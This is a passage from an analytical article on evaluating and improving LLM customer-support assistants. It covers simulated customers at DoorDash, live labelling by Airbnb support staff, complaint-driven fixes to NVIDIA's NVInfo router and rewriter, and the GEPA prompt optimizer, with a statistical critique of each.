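or about nine percentage points. The true escalation rate in simulation could be anywhere from 7 points lower than the live rate to 11 points higher. This rules out a wildly unrealistic simulator, but it would not reveal a difference of five points, and a team might release or reject a new version over a difference of that size.

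Equal average escalation rates also don't show that the same conversations escalate. If DoorDash replayed 100 live conversations, 44 of which had escalated, and the simulator escalated 46 of them at random, the averages would be close, but the simulated and live outcomes would agree for only about half of the conversations. DoorDash reports no check for this, although it could do one because every scenario comes from a known transcript. It would simulate conversations that the current chatbot has just handled, using the same version of the chatbot, and count how often the outcomes agree.

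Even a good result on that check could be misleading. The scenarios include signs that the original customer wanted a human, so the simulated customer may have escalated because its instructions hinted that it should. The rates would then match for the current chatbot, but the simulator might still fail at its purpose, which is to predict the effect of changes to the chatbot.

### How simulated customers differ from people

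*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, compared simulated customers with real people on Tau-Bench, the benchmark that Atla used, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 models played the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

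The simulated customers were more cooperative than the human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people gave them gradually. An agent that is bad at asking for missing information can therefore do well in simulation.

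*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of similar averages hiding large differences. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but at a typical success level, the simulated and human rates differed by 15 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of human attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39% of attempts at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

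Some of this gap is probably an artefact. The simulated rates came from only five runs per task, and the researchers chose the tasks by those rates, so a second round of simulations would also have given less extreme results. Their comparison of failed conversations avoids this problem. They read 45 simulated and 45 human failures and judged who had caused each one. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. In 62% of the human failures, the problem began with the customer, who might have misunderstood something or followed only part of the task.

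A team that analyzes failures in simulated traces will find plenty of mistakes in the agent's own work, and many may be worth fixing. But it will see too few of the misunderstandings that cause most failures with human users, so its counts of failure types will lead it to prioritize the wrong fixes.

The simulations were also less accurate for some customers than for others. The typical gap between simulated and human results was 12 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A team whose simulator writes only standard English would miss this difference.

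The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the rate moved from 67% to 76%. A team that upgrades its simulator between two tests could easily mistake a similar rise for an improvement in its chatbot.

### Training a more difficult customer

Lyft ran into the same problem. In its first offline test, its support agent passed more than 90% of the time. The simulated users were general-purpose models that described their problems patiently and in full, while real users were often already annoyed and didn't want to explain. Lyft therefore fine-tuned the user model on messages from its own users and gave it personas, such as a "bypasser" who demands to talk to a human at once. The agent's scores fell, though Ung and Sharma don't say by how much.

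DoorDash took the idea partly from research at Microsoft. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and maths conversations, the success rate of the assistant, also GPT-4o, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. *Flipping the Dialogue* also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, so a team can't expect a newer model to fix the problem.

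A lower score doesn't prove the simulation is more realistic, because an agent also fails when the simulated customer is confused. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The other three fine-tuned models also did poorly. Agents had less success with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

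Telling a model to behave more like a person isn't a reliable fix either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Training on conversations from the same kind of service looks more promising. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google experiment with more than 4,000 conversations between people and shopping assistants. Google randomly gave each person either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. It then built simulated shoppers using only the conversations with the helpful assistant and tested them on the bad one. A simulated shopper that relied only on a prompt stayed polite and patient. One that was fine-tuned and another that looked up similar human conversations before each message became more frustrated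 and rejected more suggestions, as people had. However, a classifier could identify nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

This is the most relevant test for an evaluation flywheel, because every change to a chatbot gives the simulated customer something new to respond to. It supports Lyft's approach, although Lyft hasn't published a comparison with live success rates. It is less encouraging for DoorDash, which says it steers its simulated customer with detailed prompts and doesn't mention fine-tuning. Those prompts also tell the customer to give the chatbot several chances before asking for a human, so if a new version were more irritating, real customers might give up on it well before the simulated ones did.

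Comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same scenarios is safer than trusting either version's score, because a simulated customer who is too easy to please will inflate both scores. But the comparison can still miss changes that matter mainly to difficult customers. If the simulated customer always lists the missing items at the start, a version that is better at asking for them will score no higher.

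Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the version that did best in simulation also does best with people. DoorDash already follows its simulations with A/B tests. If it published the simulated and live gains for a dozen past changes, including those that failed, outsiders could judge how well simulated gains predict live ones.

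## Airbnb's support staff as annotators

Simulating customers, as DoorDash does, is cheap, but someone still has to judge the replies. Airbnb tried collecting those judgments from its support staff as they answered real customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 human support agents in the US labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their normal work.

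The support staff already had help from a language model. When a customer wrote in, the system searched about ten thousand documents, including policies and help pages, and drafted two replies. Airbnb aims to answer customers on this messaging channel within hours, which left staff time for labelling.

Before the pilot, Airbnb prepared its labels offline, from logs and simulated conversations, using spreadsheets and a commercial labelling tool. Updating the models this way took three months, but with labels from live work it took weeks. This is mainly a data flywheel, because most of the labels became training examples, but Airbnb kept the most recent tenth for testing.

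### From the support screen to the model

Staff gave each case four labels. They chose the better of the two drafts, shown in random order, and marked how much better it was. They recorded whether they had used a draft, and why. They rated the relevance of each document the model had drawn on, and they added any missing knowledge, such as a policy they had relied on but the system had not found.

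Suppose a guest asks to cancel a booking. The staff member advises cancelling under a certain policy but accidentally marks that policy as irrelevant. A language model compares the label with the reply the customer received and flags the conflict. Human reviewers check a sample of labels in the same way. Zhao and colleagues list such mislabelling as a common mistake, along with preferring one draft but sending the other.

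Fixed rules then filter the labels, removing those with low review scores and keeping only clear preferences. Next, a model grader removes examples in which the reply doesn't follow its instructions. It discarded 14.3% of the examples meant for the search models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies.

If the staff member had correctly marked the policy as relevant, the label would help train two models. The retrieval model, which picks 75 candidate documents, would learn to match the policy to similar questions. The ranking model, which chooses the best eight of those, would learn to score it as relevant. The preference labels train the generation model, which writes the drafts, to make the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Airbnb then tests the retrained models and puts them back into the support system, where staff label their output.

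Airbnb trained on a mixture of old and new labels. Compared with training on new labels alone, this raised the share of relevant documents in the top eight by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

### Were the live labels better?

Human and model reviewers measured label quality by checking whether each label was consistent with what the staff member had told the customer. The agreement score averages the human and model reviewers' results.

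| Label | Offline | Live work |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Whether staff used the reply | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% |

The old tool couldn't record missing knowledge properly, so that label has no offline score.

The jump in the relevance score may not have come from the timing, because Airbnb had also changed the labelling tool. In a second experiment, covering about 2,000 cases, staff all used the new tool but labelled either during the conversation or afterwards. Timing made a clear difference only for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate labels and 63.9% for delayed ones. Staff may forget which page they looked up. For document relevance, agreement was about 95% either way, so the improvement over offline labelling probably came from the better tool or from having staff judge cases they had handled themselves.

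Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for missing knowledge immediately when a brief delay is acceptable, and collecting the other three labels after the customer has a reply. This is useful to a team whose customers expect an answer within seconds.

The benefit of immediate labelling is less certain than the average suggests. It raised agreement on missing knowledge by 18.5 points according to the model reviewer, but by only 6.5 according to the human reviewers. Zhao and colleagues defend averaging the two kinds of reviewer's scores because they correlate at above 0.90. The published averages do correlate at about that level, but largely because both kinds of reviewer scored document relevance much higher than the other labels, so the correlation doesn't establish that they agree about individual cases.

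The timing experiment also casts doubt on the result for preferred replies. Immediate labels reached only about 67% agreement there, much closer to the offline 63.5% than to the pilot's 83.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Labels can be wrong even when the agreement score is high, because staff are judging cases they handled. Someone who misremembers a policy may give the wrong advice and then mark the wrong document as relevant. The label would match the reply, so a reviewer who only compared the two would miss the mistake.

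Staff also see the model's work before they label it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much this can affect labels by asking 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. The workers' majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions. With the suggestions, GPT-4's measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model's answers were the same. The suggestions didn't make the workers any faster.

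Airbnb's staff know their subject, and whether a refund policy applies is less open to interpretation than the theme of a conversation, so the model's suggestions probably influence them less. But a busy employee might still accept a document because the system suggested it. Airbnb could check for this by having some staff find the right documents before they see the model's selection.

Labelling also takes time. The median times for the four labels add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. The mean times add up to almost 16 minutes, or nearly three hours a day, but a few very long times raise the means, and some may include interruptions. Zhao and colleagues report that the annotators stayed about as productive as their co-workers, but give no figures. At 11 cases a day each, 40 people would finish 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days, which is too short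 to show whether people keep labelling carefully once the novelty wears off. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fatigue.

### What the new labels added

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the system on cases kept for testing. The first was the existing system, whose generation model Airbnb had already trained on earlier offline labels. The other two were trained for another round, one on offline labels and one on labels from live work.

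They used these measures:

- **Recall@75** is the share of all the relevant documents that appear among the 75 the system retrieves.
- **Precision@8** is the share of the eight top-ranked documents that are relevant.
- **Helpfulness** is a score from model graders that estimates whether support staff would like the reply.
- **Citation overlap** is the number of documents cited by both the model and the staff member, divided by the number cited by either. If the model cites A and B and the person cites A, C and D, the score is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.
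- **Correctness** reflects staff reviews of whether replies are accurate and follow policy.

| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels produced better results than offline labels on every measure. But Airbnb's headline gains, such as 14.8% for precision@8, are relative to the existing system, and another round of offline labelling would have produced part of each gain. Live labelling accounts for about 30% of the improvement in precision@8, half of that in recall@75 and 60% of that in citation overlap. Of the eight documents given to the model, about 2.9 were relevant with the existing system, 3.2 after training on offline labels and 3.3 after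 training on live ones.

The test also favours the live labels, because its correct answers came from the same staff, using the same tool, as the labels that trained the winning model. That model could score higher by learning the staff's habits, such as how generously they mark a document as relevant. Testing on later cases guards against memorised answers but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer test would use cases labelled by experts who had no part in either process.

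An experiment on the filter raises a bigger doubt about where the gain came from. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the live labels without the model grader that removes bad examples, recall@75 was 0.670, precision@8 was 0.394 and citation overlap was 0.112. These are exactly the scores for offline labels. Taken at face value, live labelling brought no benefit on these three measures until the filter removed the bad examples. The paper doesn't say whether the offline labels went through the same filter. If they didn't, Airbnb might have achieved much of the improvement by filtering its old data. (Three identical scores would be an odd coincidence, so a copying error is also possible.)

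Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. In the filter experiment, the full pipeline scored 0.402 on precision@8 and 0.703 on helpfulness, slightly below its scores in the main results. These drops are about half the live labels' advantage over offline labels. In *From weeks to a day*, a later Airbnb post, Saberidokht reports that the same model grader's scores drift by about 1% between runs on identical data, while real improvements are often only 1% to 3%. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for their model scores.

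The benefit may also be smaller for better models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. A company using one of today's much stronger models shouldn't expect a gain as large as the 3-billion-parameter model's.

The staff's choices are the best evidence that the system became more useful. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the existing system's 33% of the time. Staff adoption of suggested replies also rose by 4.5%, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the original rate or say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. They also don't report adoption for the model trained on offline labels, so this result can't show that live labelling was the better method. They leave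 customer satisfaction and case resolution time to future work.

### A preferred reply may still be unusable

A staff member can prefer one draft to another but send neither. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the generation model on different sets of preferences.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
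| Clear preferences, with replies that staff used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone produced the replies that graders rated most helpful, but their citations matched the staff's less closely. When Airbnb also filtered the examples by whether staff had used the reply, citation overlap rose above its starting point, but the gain in helpfulness shrank to about a third of its size.

This is likely because a clear, friendly draft can win a comparison even if it relies on the wrong policy, whereas staff have to be more careful about what they send. The helpfulness score may also exaggerate the benefit of training on preferences, because one of its two graders was itself trained on human preferences. A team that measured only helpfulness would have chosen the version with the worst citations.

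The lesson applies to evaluation as well as training. Annotators can quickly pick the better reply, but a team also needs to know whether it was good enough to use.

### Airbnb's practice in 2026

Airbnb has since published *Eval-driven development*, a broader account of how its teams evaluate language models. In it, Girme, Miller and colleagues, including Zhao, advise teams to start by analysing failures in about 100 outputs from a prototype, then build checks for those mistakes, using code where possible. Where code won't work, they prefer three to five well-tested model graders, each with one narrow job, to 20 or 30 unreliable ones. In their approach, one person has the final say on what counts as good.

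Before trusting a grader, a team compares it with 50 to 100 examples labelled by experts and aims for agreement in the high 80s or 90s. The examples must include bad outputs, or a grader that passed everything would look perfect. If the experts disagree with each other, Girme and colleagues tell the team to resolve the disagreement before automating anything.

They illustrate the process with a fictionalised assistant that answers questions about a travel company's policies. In 15 of the first 100 replies, it invents policy details. The grader built to catch this at first agrees with the product manager only 78% of the time, because it treats accurate paraphrases as inventions. After the team rewrites the grader's instructions and adds examples, agreement rises to 88%. That figure is probably too high, because the team revises and scores the grader on the same 60 examples.

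Once the assistant is live, the team runs its checks on 5% of conversations each day, with personal details removed. People review the flagged outputs, and a weekly meeting turns new kinds of failure into tests.

Airbnb has also tried to make small changes in scores easier to trust. Saberidokht describes storing each grader's verdict and reusing it whenever the same output appears. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, so this removes a lot of random variation and saves money. It doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, since a stored mistake affects the score of every version that gives the same output.

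With faster tests, Airbnb can now make some repairs within a day, compared with weeks in the pilot. Engineers train a small add-on to the model to correct one fault, which takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor. They check that it hasn't caused regressions in areas reviewed by experts, then release it gradually, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. This method suits narrow faults rather than general retraining.

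Neither of the later accounts mentions support staff labelling cases as they work, so it isn't clear whether the pilot became routine. Even if it did, the method would now cover a smaller share of customers. Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a human in the latest quarter, according to analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). No employee rejects bad drafts or notices missing policies in those conversations, so Airbnb has to find the mistakes through its own sampling or hear about them from customers.

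## NVIDIA's employee assistant and the limits of user complaints

When no employee reads a reply before it goes out, a company depends largely on users to report the bad ones. NVIDIA tried to base an entire improvement loop on these reports for NVInfo, its internal assistant. This is the assistant whose router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the wrong place. Shukla and colleagues published enough counts for outsiders to check most of the steps. The clearest gains were in speed and cost, and more than 90% of the complaints remained unexplained.

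### How NVInfo answers a question

NVInfo is available to more than 30,000 employees, but only about 800 used it in a typical week, asking around 2,000 questions. A router sends each question to one of seven "experts", each of which searches a different source: financial reports, IT help and HR benefits, the SharePoint intranet, holiday calendars, cafeteria menus, the staff directory or company policies. A query rewriter turns the question into short search phrases. The system then retrieves documents, ranks them, writes an answer and adds citations.

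A mistake in either of the first two steps spoils the later ones. The holiday calendars don't cover vacation allowances, so the assistant told the employee who asked about Canada only that it didn't have enough information. Another employee asked about the role of the "RESS planning team". RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, but the rewriter expanded it to "Resource Planning team" and the search failed. A third employee, based in the Netherlands, asked when payday was, and the rewriter produced search phrases about the United States.

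### What the complaints contained

Employees could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a reason. In the first three months they left 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative.

| Cause of complaint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 26 | 5.25% |
| Rewriting | about 16 | 3.2% |
| Other errors | 453 | 91.5% |

The rewriting figure is an extrapolation. Staff read 250 of the 495 complaints and found 10 rewriting errors, or 4%, which would mean about 20 errors in all 495. Shukla and colleagues don't explain why they report 3.2%. The 250 complaints concerned the SharePoint expert, so the rate may not hold for questions about cafeteria menus or holidays.

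"Other errors" is a catch-all that includes failures of retrieval, ranking and answer writing, and complaints that nobody read closely enough to classify. Some may not be errors, since an employee who dislikes the vacation policy can give a thumbs-down to a correct description of it. By the reasoning Ng applied to his cat recogniser, a perfect router and a perfect rewriter together would remove at most 8.5% of the complaints. The counts therefore don't support Shukla and colleagues' claim that these two parts were the most suitable targets, though they were probably the easiest to isolate and retrain, which is a fair reason to start with them.

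A complaint alone doesn't show which component failed. "I don't have enough information" could result from the wrong expert, a bad search phrase, a retriever that missed the right page, or a page that doesn't exist. A reviewer can look for the cause by correcting one step at a time and rerunning the question. If the vacation question gets a good answer once the reviewer selects the policies expert, the router caused the failure. If it doesn't, the reviewer can rewrite the search phrase by hand and try again. NVIDIA's reviewers did this for some rewrites, but Shukla and colleagues found manual review unworkable at scale.

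*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an attempt at Amazon to automate this diagnosis. A model starts from the user's correction and works backwards through the trace to the earliest step that introduced the error. In a test on 60 failed conversations, it picked the right step 72.7% of the time. A second model then opens the suspected source before recommending a repair. It correctly distinguished missing content from wrong content 83% of the time when it opened the source, but only 33% when it didn't. However, all 60 conversations were synthetic and had a known cause. Some of NVIDIA's 453 unexplained complaints may have several causes, and others may have none.

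### A grader with 108 false alarms

NVIDIA used a model grader to find routing errors. It flagged 140 routing decisions, of which 32 were wrong, so its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 23%. Shukla and colleagues write that the grader detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms (108 ÷ 140). They don't report how many routing errors the grader missed, so readers can't calculate its true positive rate. They also don't reconcile the 32 errors with the 26 in their table of complaints.

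Low precision is tolerable when people check every flag. About one flag in four was a real routing error, compared with one complaint in 19, so the grader saved reading time. If NVIDIA had trained on the flags without checking them, the new router's training data would have included 108 wrong corrections.

The grader's prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. Its worked examples mention only four of the seven experts. In one example, the correct route for "Who is John Smith?" is benefits or policies, although NVInfo has an expert for looking up people. A grader following this example could flag the router for correctly choosing that expert.

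### The same accuracy from a smaller router

The old router was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. NVIDIA replaced it with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version. Both scored 96%, and the time per decision fell by about 70%, from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. Before fine-tuning, the small model scored 14%, about what it would get by guessing randomly among the seven experts, so the training taught it the task.

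Employees would hardly notice the speedup. An answer took about 12 seconds on average, so saving 0.18 seconds shortened the wait by 1.5%. The main benefit is that a smaller model costs less to run.

It is also doubtful that the new router makes fewer mistakes. Its training and test data came from 729 "original" examples and the 32 corrections. There were exactly 729 thumbs-up ratings, so the team seems to have treated the old router's choice as correct whenever the user liked the answer. If so, the old router was by definition right on 729 of the 761 examples, or 95.8%. That rounds to the reported 96%, and a new router could match it by copying the old one.

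After removing duplicates, NVIDIA had 685 examples and kept 40% of them, or 274, for testing. A random split would put about 13 of the 32 corrections in the test set. At 96% accuracy, the new router got about 11 test questions wrong. It may have fixed all 13 old errors and made 11 new ones, or repeated 11 of the old ones. Shukla and colleagues report that the Canada question now reaches the policies expert, but they don't give a score for the corrected examples as a group, which would have shown whether the loop fixed the failures that users complained about.

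### Five thousand examples from four mistakes

For the rewriter, NVIDIA chose four of the ten errors it had found and corrected them by hand. It gave these corrected examples and pages from the intranet to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote three questions for each page, with answers and suitable search phrases. This produced about 5,000 synthetic examples, with 80% used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. Accuracy on the test rose from 73.8% with the old 70-billion-parameter rewriter to 77.5% with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one, and latency fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

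The gain of 3.7 points amounts to about 18 more correct rewrites out of 500. If each model had faced a separate random set of 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.738 × 0.262 ÷ 500 + 0.775 × 0.225 ÷ 500) = 0.053

or 5.3 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 9. If both models answered the same questions, as seems likely, the margin depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 60 questions, with the new model winning 39 to 21, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If it happened on 150, with a score of 84 to 66, luck would be quite plausible. Shukla and colleagues don't publish this breakdown.

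A larger test of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the same generator wrote both the training and test questions. With three questions per page and a random split, about 96% of test questions would share their page with at least one training question. The generator also had stylistic instructions, such as adding a year to some searches and allowing "company" in place of "nvidia". The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of questions in this style, so it could score higher by learning the style, even if employees' searches didn't improve. The generator based every question on an existing page, but employees may ask about something that no page covers.

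In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured how much such differences matter for a student assistant at Warsaw University of Technology. They compared 1,851 questions generated from the university's documents with 322 that students submitted in a survey. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words. The students' questions averaged 6.8, and some were as short as "Timetable?". Nearly half of the students' questions had no single page that could answer them. For the rest, the right page appeared among the top five results 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 82% to 90% for synthetic questions. A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have done as well on the students' questions.

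A retriever that added keyword matching also scored highest on the synthetic test, but on the students' questions it did no better than the simpler version and took 1.7 times as long.

Synthetic tests are more reliable for some choices than for others. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found that synthetic tests ranked retrieval settings in much the same order as human-written tests, but often gave a different ranking of the models that write the answers. NVIDIA used its test to compare two models. Synthetic data can still be useful for training. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) found that query rewriters trained on synthetic rewrites led to better final answers than those trained on human ones. NVIDIA could have trained on all its synthetic examples and tested on a few hundred real questions,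 with employees judging whether the search found the right page.

Shukla and colleagues recommend gradual releases and monitoring, but they don't report whether complaints changed after the new models went live. Even that comparison would have been weak evidence, because a drop in routing complaints from 26 in one three-month period to 13 in the next would only just stand out from chance.

### Who gives a thumbs-down

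At 2,000 questions a week, employees would have asked about 26,000 in three months, so they rated fewer than one answer in twenty. They gave 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up, a ratio of 0.68, but this isn't enough to tell how often NVInfo disappointed people. The true ratio of bad experiences to good ones is 0.68 divided by how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating as satisfied users. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, the true ratio is 0.136, and 12% of answers disappointed. If both groups are equally likely to rate, the figure is 40%. If dissatisfied users are half as likely, because they give up and leave, it is 58%.

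Shukla and colleagues believe that dissatisfied users rate more often. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found signs of the opposite in a customer chat service, where a model trained on rated chats predicted that most people who left no rating were dissatisfied. So a team can't safely assume the direction or size of the bias.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to remove the bias statistically in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. In their simulations, the plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 points away from the true quality. Their best method, which groups conversations by topic, came within 4 to 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave feedback. Without good estimates, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. They suggest taking these estimates from the feedback counts, but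 those counts also depend on how good the answers are, which is what the team is trying to measure. As with an imperfect model grader, it may be simpler to have someone check a couple of hundred randomly chosen answers, no more than the 250 complaints NVIDIA's staff read.

Many users don't notice mistakes. In experiments in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), factual correctness had no significant effect on how correct users thought the answers were. An employee who is told last year's vacation allowance may well give the answer a thumbs-up, and NVIDIA's training set would then seem to count the routing as correct.

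In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures of this kind in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using a model as the annotator, they found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. That share is high partly because most of the conversations ended after one question, which left the user no chance to object. Among longer conversations, it was 50%. Both shares depend on a model's judgment of what counts as a failure, but even at 50%, a team that relied on complaints would miss half of the failures.

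NVIDIA's privacy policies limited the storage of complete questions and answers, and staff had to remove personal information. This leaves even less evidence to work with and can hide the cause of a failure. If the team had deleted "I am based in the Netherlands" from the payday question, a search for American paydays would have looked reasonable.

### Complaints in the next message

Users who never leave a rating may still object in the conversation. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to leave explicit ratings at 1% to 3%. In the ChatGPT conversations the paper used, a model had found signs of dissatisfaction in 12% and of satisfaction in 5%. A follow-up message can also be more informative than a thumbs-down. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and replies "I said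 YES or NO only". NVInfo's monitoring covers repeated questions and abandoned sessions, but the published error counts use only thumbs-down ratings.

Detecting these signals automatically is harder. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested detectors on a harder version of the problem, using 824 messages from users who had marked which answers dissatisfied them. They scored each detector by its average precision across all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score about 18%, while GPT-5.1, a newer model, scored 26% and the best method scored 33%. Some false alarms came from ordinary changes of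 subject, which can look like a user giving up on a bad answer.

The best method in that study used a small model trained on the data, but comparing a message with the user's previous one worked almost as well. The comparison suits repeated questions, such as when an employee asks about "RESS planning team" and then about "Real Estate & Site Services planning". The second message shows that the first attempt failed and supplies a better search phrase. If the employee gives up and asks a colleague instead, there is no second message to compare.

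Other signals come from behavior outside the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of where people were looking. With these data, accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person preferred rose from 55% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data, which few employees would want their company to collect for so small a gain.

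Researchers disagree about how useful follow-up messages are once a team has found them. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to address users' objections. This often helped on short benchmark questions but hurt on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that model graders miss the benefit. When they gave a strong model the user's objection, it fixed the problem in 89% of real cases, compared with 70% without it. But when only the answer written with the objection fixed the problem, a grader comparing the two answers chose it 34% of the time.

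The real-data result is less certain than these percentages suggest, because the check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human judgments (a kappa of 0.24). The same check agreed well with people (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers planted known errors in answers. The grader still chose the strong model's corrected answer only 55% of the time in that experiment, so the blind spot appears to be real.

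This favors turning the user's objection into a specific test. A general grader might give a fluent answer about the Resource Planning team the higher score, but a check for "Real Estate & Site Services" would fail it. Someone first has to decide whether the objection applies to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of the feedback they extracted as applying to other users. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and would make poor tests for everyone else.

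## GEPA and automatic prompt rewriting

A check for "Real Estate & Site Services" can catch a wrong answer about the RESS team, but someone still has to decide what to change. Usually that person reads a few failures, adds a line to the prompt and reruns the tests. Prompt optimizers automate this work. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a language model reads traces of failures and rewrites the prompt. Several research groups tested GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, in 2026.

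### How GEPA works

GEPA starts with a prompt, a set of examples and a grader. The grader gives each output a score and, ideally, a written comment, such as an error message or a list of the criteria that the output failed. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, on which it compares prompts. It then repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

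1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the system on a few feedback examples and record the traces, scores and comments.
3. Have a language model read this material, work out what went wrong and write a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same few examples and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

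At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. If a system has several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it picks a prompt to edit. Suppose one prompt for a leasing assistant handles tours well, while another has a lower average score but is the only one that gets maintenance requests right. An optimizer that always edited the prompt with the best average would lose the second prompt's instructions for maintenance requests. GEPA keeps each candidate that has the best score, or ties for it, on at least one validation example, unless another candidate does at least as well on every example and better on some. It then picks among the remaining candidates at random, favoring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with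 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt.

In one task, a system searches for a document, summarises it and then searches again for whatever is missing. The starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for related information that the first document didn't cover. It also included an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The general advice is sensible, but the Madeira example looks as if it came from a training question.

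### What the original experiment found

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require information from several documents, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without revealing private details. The other two are sets of maths problems. They compared GEPA mainly with MIPROv2, an optimizer that also adds worked examples to the prompt, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Shopify used. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100.

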